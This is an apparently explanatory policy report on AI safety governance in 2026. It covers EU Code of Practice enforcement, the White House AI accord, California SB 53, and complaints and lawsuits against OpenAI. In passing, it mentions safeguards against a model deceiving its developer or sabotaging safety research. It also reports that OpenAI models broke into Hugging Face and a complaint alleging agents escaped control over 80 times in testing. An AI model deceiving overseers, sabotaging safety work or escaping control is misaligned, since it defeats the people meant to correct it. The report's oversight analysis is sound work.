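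Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. So departing from Commitment 8 is not automatically an offence, unlike departing from a framework in California. But a signatory that ignored its promises would find it harder to convince the Commission that it had met its duties under the Act.

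The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose Fennick has $2 billion in yearly revenue. One serious violation could cost it $1 million in California, up to $3 million in New York for a repeat violation, and $60 million in the EU. The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than any of these fines, because Fennick could treat a fine as a cost of launching on time.

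### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee should hear from all of them and make sure someone fixes the problems they find.

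This structure is sensible and quite similar to Commitment 8. But the accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
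| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties or enforcer. The auditors may be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies promise only to "aim" for the board meeting.

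Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Until then, its main value is probably that outsiders can check a few simple facts in January, such as whether each company has named an auditor.

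A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable indirectly. If a company announced that it had an auditor but had never hired one, a state could accuse it of misleading the public. California is making a similar argument against OpenAI.

### Accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "High" for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

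According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

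This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI published the clarification with the release it affected, so nobody outside the company could challenge that reading beforehand. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. If it had done so here, it might well have had to add the safeguards.

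The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. This time it relied on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May as its official framework under SB 53. The framework describes risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the safety reports for its GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

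OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It has some basis for this claim, because it promises in its framework to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 separately requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, including the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, it should have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it would have to explain why its framework allowed it to skip one of the four risks listed there.

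The state's own lawsuit is much larger. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Attorney General opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. No court has tested these claims yet.

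The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This is possibly because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and the Attorney General also wants a court to order OpenAI to change what it does. SB 53 could still be relevant, because lawyers can use the unfair competition law against conduct that another statute forbids.

Private groups are also relying on the Unfair Competition Law, since they can't sue for penalties under SB 53 themselves. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asked a court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Three other organisations joined the suit.

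These cases suggest that general laws against misleading the public may be at least as important as the new AI laws, particularly when a company's private conduct differs from its public promises. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Does the law reward vague promises?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write loose rules that are hard to break. Fennick makes about 2,000 changes a year. Suppose its framework promises that every change will pass the filter test first, and 1% of changes go live without it. Fennick could then be fined up to $20 million a year in California for those 20 departures from its framework. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the Attorney General might struggle to prove any departure, so Fennick's lawyers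 would probably recommend that wording.

California's legislature considered two measures that would have made this harder, but left both out of the final Act. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing in "specific detail" and, from 2030, to have a yearly outside audit of whether they had substantially complied.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one to comply with the law and one they describe as more ambitious. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Critics can reasonably conclude that both companies keep their most demanding commitments out of the frameworks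 they could be fined for violating.

The legal documents cover more kinds of danger than the voluntary ones. Anthropic's legal document covers hacking and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's covers loss of control and sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. The law seems to have broadened the companies' promises, even if it has not made them more precise. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, OpenAI has followed its voluntary framework more visibly than its legal one.

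The laws also can't be the only cause of the vagueness, because the loose phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 were there before SB 53 took effect. Companies have other reasons to avoid precise promises, such as uncertain science and wanting to keep their options open.

The law may still apply to a framework that a company calls voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework seem to fit that description, so the Attorney General could argue that their promises are binding too. The companies would answer that the Act requires one framework and that they have clearly identified it. Even if they won, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

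Companies still have an incentive to be vague. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's best defence was that its own wording was ambiguous, and a regulator that always accepted this defence would encourage companies to write vaguely. New York's office is in a better position to prevent this because it can write rules to implement the Act, perhaps including what "in detail" means. A state can also negotiate a specific promise when a company needs something from it. For example, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the safety concessions that California obtained before OpenAI restructured in 2025.

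A company can also limit its legal risk while keeping its promise precise. Fennick could publish a rule that a change goes live only if it has a recorded test result within the board's current limit or an exception signed in advance. The looser filter for the vaccine maker would comply, because two officers signed for it. The filter that ran for 11 days would break the rule, and the Attorney General could prove the violation from Fennick's own records.
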